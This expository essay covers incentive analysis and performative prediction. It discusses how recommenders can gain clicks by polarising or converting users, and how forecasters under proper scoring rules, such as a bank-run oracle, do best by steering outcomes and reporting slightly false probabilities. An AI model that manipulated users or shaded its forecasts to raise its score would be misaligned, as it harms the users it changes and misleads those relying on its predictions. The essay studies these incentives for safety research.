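# Agent incentives in decision systems: causal influence diagrams and the limits of performative prediction

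## Systems that change what they are scored on

Incentive analysis is an area of AI safety research that studies which parts of the world an AI system would score better by influencing. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of causes and effects that includes both the system's choice and its score. A neighbouring field, performative prediction, studies forecasts that change what they forecast. Both fields start from a gap in the usual theory of machine learning, which assumes that the system does not affect the world its data comes from, although very often it does.

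*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a partial solution by showing that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. So a public forecaster can be right either because it understood the world or because its forecast changed the outcome to match.

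### Two ways to a better score

Suppose the owners of a content recommender, a program that picks which posts or videos a user sees, score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that such a system can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so they are easier to predict.

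A system that selects content might change who its users are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, and this can look like an improvement in the outlet's own figures. The system might also change what a given person likes. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably makes the reader more interested in such content later. They call this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its input data also changes, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause the snow.

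Such shifts can be harmless or even welcome. People install collision alarms because the warnings lead drivers to brake, which prevents the predicted collisions. Krueger and colleagues see a problem because designers often care how a system reaches high accuracy, while the score measures only the accuracy.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two mechanisms learning and steering, and they write the total as an exact sum. A deployed model's expected loss (its average error, so lower is better) equals its loss on today's data plus the change in loss when the data shifts in response to the model. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.20 on today's data, and deploying it shifts the data so that the loss falls by 0.05. Its final loss is 0.15, the same as that of a model that reached 0.15 through learning and shifted nothing. The identity is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it shows that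 an owner cannot use the final loss alone to distinguish the two cases.

A thermostat that scores well by heating the room is unobjectionable. A system that scores well by changing a person's opinions is more troubling, partly because the person may never have asked for the change, and partly because the changed person then does the scoring. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a toy example. At each step, an AI system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the material at first, so the first exposure earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later exposure at +100. Three steps of exposure total +100, and for any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy exposes Bob every time.

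Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that maximise total engagement are in much the same position, because each click reflects what the user is like at that moment. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes the similar but more general claim that training a recommender over long horizons gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

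Bob's case is awkward because his later self approves of what happened to him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the converted Bob would always want to see them. Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable. For example, it would fit a trainer who bullies a reluctant client into loving running. Calculation can therefore reveal an incentive to change someone, but people still have to judge whether the change is harmful.

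The evidence that real feeds change opinions is mixed. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) contrasts two experiments. During the 2020 US election, researchers changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. A later experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect. The researchers randomly assigned US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching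 the algorithm off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that users had followed conservative activist accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards.

This is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change opinions. Engagement also rose, but the comparison of feeds does not show whether the change in opinion produced any of the increase, and incentive analysis is largely about that link.

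Clementson is interested in a slower effect. Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and they change what they post, which changes what the feed can later select from. This is also auto-induced distributional shift as Krueger and colleagues define it, even if no reader ever changes their mind.

### Forecasts and actions

A prediction system is scored on how well its output matches an outcome. A decision system outputs an action and can be scored on any measure of what follows from it. A bank's credit-risk model is a prediction system if it outputs a probability of default and the bank checks that probability against whether the borrower repaid. A recommender that earns a point per click is a decision system, because its score depends only on what the user does after seeing a post, and there is no correct value for the post to match.

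Many deployed systems influence the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that grants a loan whenever the predicted risk is below a threshold, and that may charge riskier-looking customers more interest. Higher interest makes default more likely, so a prediction of high risk can help cause the default. Predictions of low risk can also make repayment more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives a lending example in which a model that predicts less risk leads to more low-interest loans, and some people who had looked risky are then able to repay. Customers may also react to the model, for instance by changing their payment patterns to suit it.

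When one system makes both the forecast and the decision, its incentives depend on how the bank scores it. If the score rewards only accuracy, a loan that is certain to fail is as good as one that is certain to succeed, since both are easy to forecast. A system scored on profit does worse when a loan fails. The same software with the same customers could therefore gain from pushing them in different directions, depending on the score.

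Scoring a system on accuracy can also penalise it for doing its job. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that forecast which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If a student who was confidently forecast to fail graduates because of that help, the forecast counts as an error.

Recommenders can also be either prediction systems or decision systems. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. The platform has a prediction system if it scores the model on how accurately it predicts the click, and a decision system if it scores the model on clicks. Performative prediction handles the accuracy case with a distribution map, which maps each model to the data its deployment would produce, but it is less clear how far this helps when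 an action is scored on something other than accuracy.

### Causes, policies and incentives

Incentive analysis takes its basic terms from the study of cause and effect. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a house alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set it off, and the alarm affects whether the security company calls.

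To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. An intervention can affect only variables reached by following the arrows forward. Triggering the alarm by hand may lead to a call from the company, but it doesn't cause a burglary or an earthquake. Observing a variable can also provide information about its causes, so someone who merely hears the alarm learns something about whether there is a burglar.

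In a graph with a decision-maker, the policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into a decision, and the objective is the quantity it is trained to increase. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a user's step count, with the user's fitness as its objective. The system uses the step count as a proxy for physical activity, which it cannot measure directly. Its policy is whatever rule it uses to turn step counts into calorie recommendations.

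In this literature, a system has an incentive for any behaviour that would raise its score. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define an incentive for a behaviour as existing if the behaviour increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that the system receives during training. Everitt and colleagues speak of secondary objectives, which arise from the goal and the environment together. For example, if nothing a recommender displayed could shift its users' opinions, it would have no incentive to shift them, whatever its objective.

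A system can have an incentive without wanting anything. The incentive depends on how the system is scored and on the world it acts in, so it would be the same if the system were a lookup table that engineers filled in by trial and error. This is much of the concept's appeal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers apply causal models to AI safety, note that one can study incentives without fully understanding a system's internal workings.

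A system's incentives do not fully determine its behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has limited data, insufficient training or low capacity, or because its learning process settles on a mediocre solution. Conversely, a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to do so. They reserve the word "intent" for systems that reliably act on an incentive through something like planning, and they stress that this is not a claim about machine minds. The training method also affects whether a system acts on an incentive. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, as may happen with a recommender whose training does not account for how its choices change its future users.

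### A recommender with invented figures

A design problem from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) is a convenient test case. The designers of a recommender want it to collect clicks by suiting its posts to each user's interests, but they do not want it to use polarising content to manipulate users into clicking more predictably.

In a simplified version, the recommender chooses once for each user between plain and polarising posts. Users start out moderate and become polarised only if they see polarising posts. Their click rate then depends on both the kind of post and their opinion. The recommender is a decision system because its score is the click rate.

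| User's opinion | Click rate on plain posts | Click rate on polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Polarised | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The four figures and the rule about opinions are invented, and the rule is stronger than the evidence from X supports. Gauthier and colleagues found that neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. The table includes all four cells to separate the post's effect on clicks from the opinion's effect. Two of the cells describe cases that never arise when the recommender makes only one choice, since it then never shows polarising posts to someone who stays moderate, or plain posts to someone it has polarised.

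An analyst vetting a recommender system first has to choose a framework. Performative prediction may be enough if the system makes forecasts and the concern is that they will become inaccurate after deployment. If the concern is what the system gains by changing its users, incentive analysis may be needed. The analyst then draws a causal influence diagram, which requires committing to what causes what, and uses it to test which variables the system has an incentive to respond to and which it has an incentive to influence. If a test reveals an incentive the designers do not want, they can change the objective and test again. Finally, they train the system and check what it does.

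## Deciding whether performative prediction answers the question

An analyst who suspects that a system gains by changing its users can reasonably start with performative prediction, because this framework includes a model's effect on its own data in the problem. The founding paper, *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), keeps most of the usual theory of machine learning but drops the assumption that the data distribution is fixed. Under that assumption, a designer looks for the model parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts) with the lowest average loss on the fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* instead lets the distribution depend on the model through a distribution map, written D(θ).

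They call the average loss of a deployed model its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

Here z is one data point (usually a person's features and an outcome), ℓ is the loss, and E is the average. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the data.

Performative prediction defines two senses in which a model can be the best. A model is performatively stable if, on the data its deployment produces, no other model would do better, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which measures how each model does on the data its own deployment would produce. The usual theory assumes that deployment doesn't change the data, and in that case the two definitions pick out the same model.

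### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on a visible feature X, which is either 1 or −1, and on the published forecast. The model forecasts a ½ + θX chance of heads, and the actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ measures how much the feature matters, and ε measures how strongly the coin responds to the forecast. The loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

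A forecaster who ignores the feedback sets θ = μ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The table gives the results for X = 1. The case X = −1 is a mirror image with the same losses.

| Model | θ | Forecast | True chance of heads | Randomness left in the coin | Squared error of the forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
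| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.183 |

The performative risk is the sum of the two columns before it. If the true chance of heads is q, the coin's randomness adds q(1 − q) to the risk, even for a perfect forecaster. The squared error measures how far the forecast is from q.

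The forecaster who ignores feedback announces 0.70, which raises the chance to 0.74. The stable forecast of 0.75 is exactly right. The optimal forecast is wrong by almost 7 percentage points, but it has the lowest risk because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

Under Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering, the optimal model's whole advantage over the stable one comes from steering, although it is scored only on accuracy. On the stable model's data, where the chance of heads is 0.75, the optimal model has a loss of 0.194, which is worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying the optimal model then moves the chance of heads to 0.767, and its loss falls by 0.011.

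### When retraining settles

In practice, most firms collect new data, retrain and deploy again rather than look for the performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised version of this process, in which each round finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. For the coin, each round replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0.2, the parameter goes to 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. It does not converge to 0.333, because each new model is fitted to the latest data as if that data were fixed.

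In general, whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the parameters by some distance never moves the data distribution by more than ε times that distance. Movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. The coin's ε is its sensitivity in this sense.

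Whether retraining converges also depends on the shape of the loss. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. The larger γ is, the less the best model moves when the data change. Let β be a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β.

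They also construct cases in which retraining never settles because one of these conditions fails. A simple illustration is an outcome that is 0 when the forecast is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon excluded such jumps in the outcome by assuming that it responds continuously to the forecast.

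The same paper tests retraining on a simulated lender built from a public credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could adjust three of their ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The applicants' responses came from a formula, so the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about real borrowers.

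A stable model is often a reasonable substitute for an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. When feedback is weak, this distance can be small. In the coin example, the two values of θ differ by 0.083, and their risks differ by about 0.004.

However, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that the guarantee can be empty when L is large. In a version of their example with simple numbers, the data is a single value, z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to the stable point θ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so this is the worst model available.

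An owner can check for stability by training a new model on data already in hand and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Optimality is much harder to certify, because the data produced under one model is usually a poor guide to the data another would produce. The owner has to experiment or assume a model of how people respond. Miller and colleagues propose deploying many randomly chosen models, estimating the response, and then optimising against that estimate. In their credit simulator, this method found more accurate models than retraining did. For a recommender, though, it would mean experimenting on users to learn how far the system can shift them, and then using the results to optimise the system.

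### Accurate forecasts with bad results

Morgenstern doubted that a public economic forecast could be accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, is more optimistic about forecasts that affect outcomes but not people's recorded features. For these, a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. The proof builds on algorithms that stay calibrated even when an adversary picks the outcomes, so the result holds even if people react perversely to a forecast. Unlike earlier results, it doesn't require the data to respond smoothly to the forecast. This matters for the school forecasts of graduation, because counsellors may help only students below some threshold, which makes the outcome jump at that point.

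Calibration alone does not guarantee a low loss. For yes-or-no outcomes under squared loss, Perdomo shows that forecasts satisfying a demanding form of calibration are also performatively stable, but he gives an example in which their loss is as high as possible. In this example, a forecast p of at most 0.5 produces a true chance of p + 0.01, and any higher forecast produces p − 0.01. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number can be calibrated to within any tolerance, with a loss of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, gives a loss of 0.01, because it makes the event almost impossible or almost certain.

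Perdomo concludes that if accuracy is the criterion, a good predictor has to steer outcomes. Someone worried about manipulation could take the same example as a warning. A forecaster gets the lowest loss by settling the outcome in advance, and the loss is the same whichever outcome the forecaster picks.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples of how this can affect patients. If a model forecasts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the forecast look accurate. A model that predicts readmission can look wrong for the same reason as the school forecasts, because staff arrange follow-up care that keeps high-risk patients out of hospital. Ranking the two models by accuracy would favour the one associated with the death.

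Lending has a similar problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a default costs the lender money and also impoverishes the borrower, and that ordinary training usually leaves out the harm to the borrower. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found that common fairness rules, imposed as constraints on a lending model, may fail to help a disadvantaged group over the long run. So measuring accuracy and fairness only at the moment of prediction can miss what happens to people afterwards.

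### The recommender as a performative problem

The framework can also describe the recommender from the previous section, whose figures are invented. The data record each user's opinion and how likely they are to click on each kind of post, and the loss is 1 minus the click rate. The two policies are always showing plain posts and always showing polarising ones.

| Policy | Loss with moderate users | Loss with polarised users |
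|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Polarising | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The plain policy is stable because plain posts leave users moderate and do better with moderate users. The polarising policy is also stable, because polarising posts change users in ways that make such posts do better with them. The polarising policy is optimal because its performative risk is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the plain policy.

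A designer who starts with plain posts and retrains on the resulting data would never switch to polarising ones. A designer who searches for the performative optimum would choose polarising posts, as would one who ran a trial long enough for opinions to change and then picked the policy with more clicks. The choice of policy therefore depends on how the designer trains the system, even when the users and the score are the same.

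The calculation correctly ranks the policies by clicks. But someone who saw only the two risks could not tell that the extra clicks came from changed opinions, and would have no reason to object to the polarising policy, which is the better model by this measure.

The basic distribution map also has no memory. It assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Real feeds may violate this assumption. On X, for instance, the opinions of people using the chronological feed may depend on whether they used the algorithmic feed before. Researchers have extended the framework to environments with memory, but an analyst who uses the basic version for a recommender should know about this limit.

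### Incentives of the people being predicted

The incentives discussed in papers on performative prediction are usually those of people who adapt to a model, not those of the system itself. In strategic classification, for example, a bank deploys a model of creditworthiness, and applicants change their features to get a better result.

Perdomo and colleagues model each applicant as weighing the benefit of a better prediction against the effort of changing. In their simulation, the benefit grows in proportion to the fall in predicted risk, and the effort grows with the square of the change. The best response is to move each adjustable feature from x to x − εθ, where θ is now the weight the bank's model gives that feature. Applicants therefore make the largest changes to the features with the largest weights, and they change them more when changing takes less effort. The simulation assumes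 that these changes don't affect whether applicants repay. In reality some would, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the same model can describe people who improve themselves as well as people who game the test.

The bank also has an incentive, but it arises when the bank chooses a model rather than when applicants respond to it. If the bank anticipates those responses and chooses the model with the lowest loss after applicants have adapted, it has found the performative optimum. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one party commits first and the other responds. The bank may then gain by inducing some changes in applicants and preventing others. Knowing why applicants adapt is not enough to identify which of those changes benefit the bank.

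The standard assumptions about applicants are also fragile. Jagadeesan and colleagues, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, showed that stable models can cease to exist when some fraction of applicants do not act strategically. They also found that, across a broad class of alternative assumptions about behaviour, the decision rules that are optimal for perfectly rational applicants maximise social burden, a measure of the cost the rules impose on people. A bank that chose its model this way could achieve a low loss while making applicants spend heavily to qualify.

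Many performative effects involve no strategy of this kind. For example, drivers who fill an empty road because a navigation service recommended it are only trying to get home.

### Is the framework too narrow?

The main argument that performative prediction is too narrow to analyse incentives concerns its distribution map, D(θ), which takes a model and returns a distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the map posits no mechanism for the change in distribution. A recommender might get more clicks because its posts suit people better, because it changes their opinions, or because it drives away users who rarely click, and D(θ) combines these effects. Most of the literature also studies prediction losses, whereas many of the systems that worry safety researchers take actions and collect rewards.

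The second complaint is weaker than it looks, because the definition of performative risk doesn't require a loss that measures accuracy. Perdomo mentions using −y, the negative of the outcome, as a loss that favours models that raise the outcome. Miller and colleagues argue that in social settings the loss should balance accuracy against the harm a model causes by changing the data. If the recommender's designers added a penalty of 0.4 for each polarised user, the polarising policy's risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and plain posts, at 0.5, would have the lower risk.

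With a pure outcome loss, where the loss is −y and the data are the outcomes people produced, every model has the same loss on any fixed dataset. Every model is therefore stable, so the designer can't use stability to choose between them. The models differ only in how they change the data. Performative optimality still makes sense, so the framework can describe a decision system, but results about retraining become much less useful.

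The overlap with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns actions from rewards, supports the same conclusion. Perdomo and colleagues write that one can recast any performative prediction problem as a reinforcement learning problem, or as a simpler bandit problem, in which the system repeatedly picks an option and observes its reward. They also write that one can treat reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, because a policy determines which states and actions occur, and that sequence can serve as the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues find the basic setting of performative prediction closer to a bandit problem because it lacks memory. However, someone who deploys a predictive model can observe the whole resulting distribution, while a bandit learner sees only its reward.

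Later work has moved closer to decisions. In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy changes how the environment responds to actions. A recommender's users might react differently to the same post after months of using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Mandal and colleagues, who proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the environment is not too sensitive. Kim and Perdomo studied choices from a finite set of decisions. They showed that, for sufficiently simple classes of models and losses, one learned model of how outcomes respond can be enough to find the best decision rule for any loss in the class.

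The complaint about mechanisms also has a reply. Perdomo and colleagues say that D(θ) can be read as the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters in some underlying causal graph. Some later papers draw the graph. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, for instance, features affect both the prediction and the outcome, and the prediction also affects the outcome. So the framework is compatible with causal analysis. Comparing two recommenders can test whether its usual results reveal the cause that matters.

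Suppose the first recommender is the one already described. In the second, polarising posts still polarise users and get more clicks, but users' opinions don't affect what they click.

| Click rate | Moderate user, plain post | Moderate user, polarising post | Polarised user, plain post | Polarised user, polarising post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recommender | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Second recommender | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

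In both cases, deploying plain posts produces moderate users and a click rate of 0.5, while deploying polarising posts produces polarised users and a click rate of 0.8. Anyone who recorded opinions and clicks after each deployment would therefore find the same data, performative risks and optimal policy in both cases. But changing opinions raises the first recommender's score, while for the second it is a side effect that does not raise the score. Incentive analysis would find an incentive to influence opinion, called an instrumental control incentive, only in the first case.

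If the designers could stop the posts from changing anyone's opinion, the first recommender would do better with plain posts (0.5) than with polarising ones (0.4). The second would still show polarising posts, and the designers would have to accept them or find another reason to object.

Performative prediction can distinguish the two recommenders if the analyst also knows how moderate users respond to polarising posts. The split between learning and steering then differs between them. For the first recommender, switching from plain to polarising posts raises the loss to 0.6 on current users, and the change in users then lowers it by 0.4. For the second, the switch lowers the loss to 0.2 immediately, and the change in users contributes nothing. But once opinions have adjusted, no moderate user sees polarising posts under either policy, so the analyst needs a separate experiment or a causal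 assumption to determine how they would respond. The analyst would look for this information only after asking whether the extra clicks came from changing users' opinions.

Even then, the steering term is a single total. If polarising posts also drove moderates off the platform, part of the 0.4 would come from losing users and part from changing those who stayed. To separate these two effects, the analyst would have to say which variables affect which others, as one does when drawing a causal influence diagram.

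The recent surveys reflect the field's priorities. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort settings by how much the designer knows about the distribution map, and algorithms by whether they aim for stability or optimality. Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, come closer to the causal question by presenting Pagan and colleagues' classification of feedback loops. It distinguishes, among other cases, decisions that change a person's characteristics, decisions that change the outcome, and decisions that change who appears in the data. This is a useful checklist of what a model might change, but an analyst would still have to work out which changes improve the model's score.

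### How much power, and what for

Performative power, a measure introduced by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, comes closest to addressing the concern about manipulation. To compute it, an analyst picks a population, a set of actions a firm could take, and a way to measure changes in people's data. The firm's performative power is the largest average change that any of those actions would cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner intend it partly for competition cases, in which regulators need to know how far a platform can steer its users.

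Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a thought experiment involving Google Search and a rival shopping-comparison site. In it, 80 per cent of the site's search referrals come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while the site holds one of the top two places. Experiments suggest that consistently moving a top result down can cut its traffic by as much as 66 per cent, and they assume an average effect 20 per cent smaller. Google could therefore influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Some of these inputs are assumptions, so the figure mainly illustrates the method, which needs no theory of why people click on higher results.

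This kind of measurement would be valuable in an incentive analysis. The survey shows that, under some technical conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can gain from steering, so zero power over users' opinions would rule out the problem.

High performative power does not establish an incentive, however. If a change from moderate to polarised scores 1, the invented recommender, starting from plain posts, has the maximum performative power of 1 over its users' opinions. If polarised users clicked on polarising posts at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the recommender would have the same power, but using it would reduce its clicks.

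I think the claim that performative prediction cannot express these problems is therefore wrong, or at least badly overstated.

With a general loss and detailed enough data, performative prediction can describe the recommender and even isolate the gain from changed opinions. The gap is in the questions its users normally ask: how well a model will do once the world has responded to it, and how to find a model that does well.

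Performative prediction addresses the right question for many deployed systems. A bank whose credit forecasts drift after every release needs to know how strongly borrowers respond, whether retraining will converge, and how much accuracy it would lose by using a stable model. Performative prediction provides measurable quantities and proofs for these problems, and the bank can use them without knowing why borrowers behave as they do. A causal diagram would require the bank to assume an explanation of their behavior that might be wrong.

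Whether a system profits from changing people depends on which causal path produces its gain, so an analyst worried about this has to identify that path. This applies to forecasters as well as recommenders. When a coin's bias responds to the forecast, the optimal model outputs only a probability and is rewarded only for accuracy, but it still does best by shifting the bias. Some researchers are therefore looking for scoring rules that would remove the reward for doing so.

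## Checking whether a forecaster gains by steering the outcome

A scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome that followed, and the forecaster tries to maximize its expected score. The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster should therefore report what it believes.

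This property interests AI safety researchers because strictly proper rules look like a natural training objective for oracle AI, a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. But in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that the guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasts can't affect outcomes, and they work out what happens when forecasts can.

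One of their examples is the quadratic score. It equals twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. It ranks forecasts in the same order as squared error does. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and true chance q, the expected score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

If the forecast can't affect q, the first two terms are fixed, and the forecaster does best by setting p = q, which removes the penalty. But if q depends on p, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable, as the optimal forecast did for the coin. The first two terms add up to 0.5 when q is 0.5, 0.82 when q is 0.1 or 0.9, and 1 when q is 0 or 1.

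Other strictly proper scoring rules have the same weakness, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a bowl-shaped function of the true probabilities and so rises towards at least some of the extremes.

### Forecasts that come true once published

Oesterheld and colleagues write f(p) for the probabilities that result from publishing the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so it is accurate after people react to it. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because people can safely base decisions on such a forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, the fixed points are exactly the performatively stable forecasts. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, as in Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result. There is only one if changing the forecast always changes the resulting probabilities by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of the change in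 the forecast.

Their example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Their formula for this response has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Combining the formula with the quadratic score gives the following results.

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
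|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

An honest forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe scores the same as one that probably ruins it. The best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which is slightly false and the worst of the four for the bank.

This is not a rare case. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the slope of the expected score as the forecast changes is

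4(f(p) − p) + 4f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is how much the true chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. If the outcome tends to follow the forecast, the second term pushes the forecast away from even odds. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so an honest forecast between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the second term is also zero. This requires either a forecast of exactly 50 per cent or an outcome that doesn't respond at all to small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any twice-differentiable strictly proper rule. If nature draws the response f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that an optimal forecast strictly inside the range is a fixed point is zero.

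The same formula limits how dishonest the best forecast can be. Setting the slope to zero shows that the error, p − f(p), equals f′(p)(p − ½). If the true chance moves by at most 0.2 points for each point the forecast moves, the best forecast is wrong by at most 10 percentage points, and by less if it is close to even odds. The corresponding limit is less than half as large for the logarithmic score, which developers use, with its sign reversed, as the loss when they train language models to predict text.

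Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with simple linear responses to see how large the errors typically are. With two outcomes and weak or moderate feedback, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random responses and solved 948 of them within the time they allowed. The average distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common. These figures depend on how the responses were drawn, so they don't measure how far a real oracle would mislead people.

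### What steering does to the outcome

Steering can make forecasts inaccurate, and it also changes what happens. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) measures both effects. "Bias" is the average gap between the forecast and the true mean of the outcome. "Mean shift" is how far that mean differs from what it would have been if forecasts had no influence. The paper compares a forecaster that minimises performative risk with a naive one that repeats the last mean it observed.

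In one scenario, a company forecasts how often its drug works, and optimism about the drug improves patients' results through the placebo effect. Suppose the drug would cure 70 per cent of patients without this effect, and the actual cure rate is a weighted average of that figure and the forecast, with a weight of 0.2 on the forecast. The naive forecaster announces 70 per cent, which is correct. The forecaster that minimises performative risk announces 76.7 per cent, and 71.3 per cent of patients recover. This forecast is more than 5 percentage points too high, yet it reduces the expected squared error only from 0.210 to 0.207. If the weight on the forecast were 0.5 or more, the forecast that minimises performative risk would be 100 per cent.

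The extra recoveries are welcome, but the exaggeration may make it harder for doctors to find the most effective drug.

The finding that minimising performative risk amplifies side effects, compared with the naive method, applies mainly when outcomes move in the same direction as forecasts. Traffic forecasts have negative feedback, because drivers crowd onto a road that they expect to be clear. If drivers have time to respond before the forecaster is scored, the naive forecaster shifts traffic further than one that anticipates the response. But if the forecaster updates faster than drivers can respond, and the feedback is strong, the forecasts that minimise long-run performative risk can swing between extremes and cause traffic to do the same. The model also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a linear response, although Tsoy and colleagues argue that it approximates weak responses of other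 kinds.

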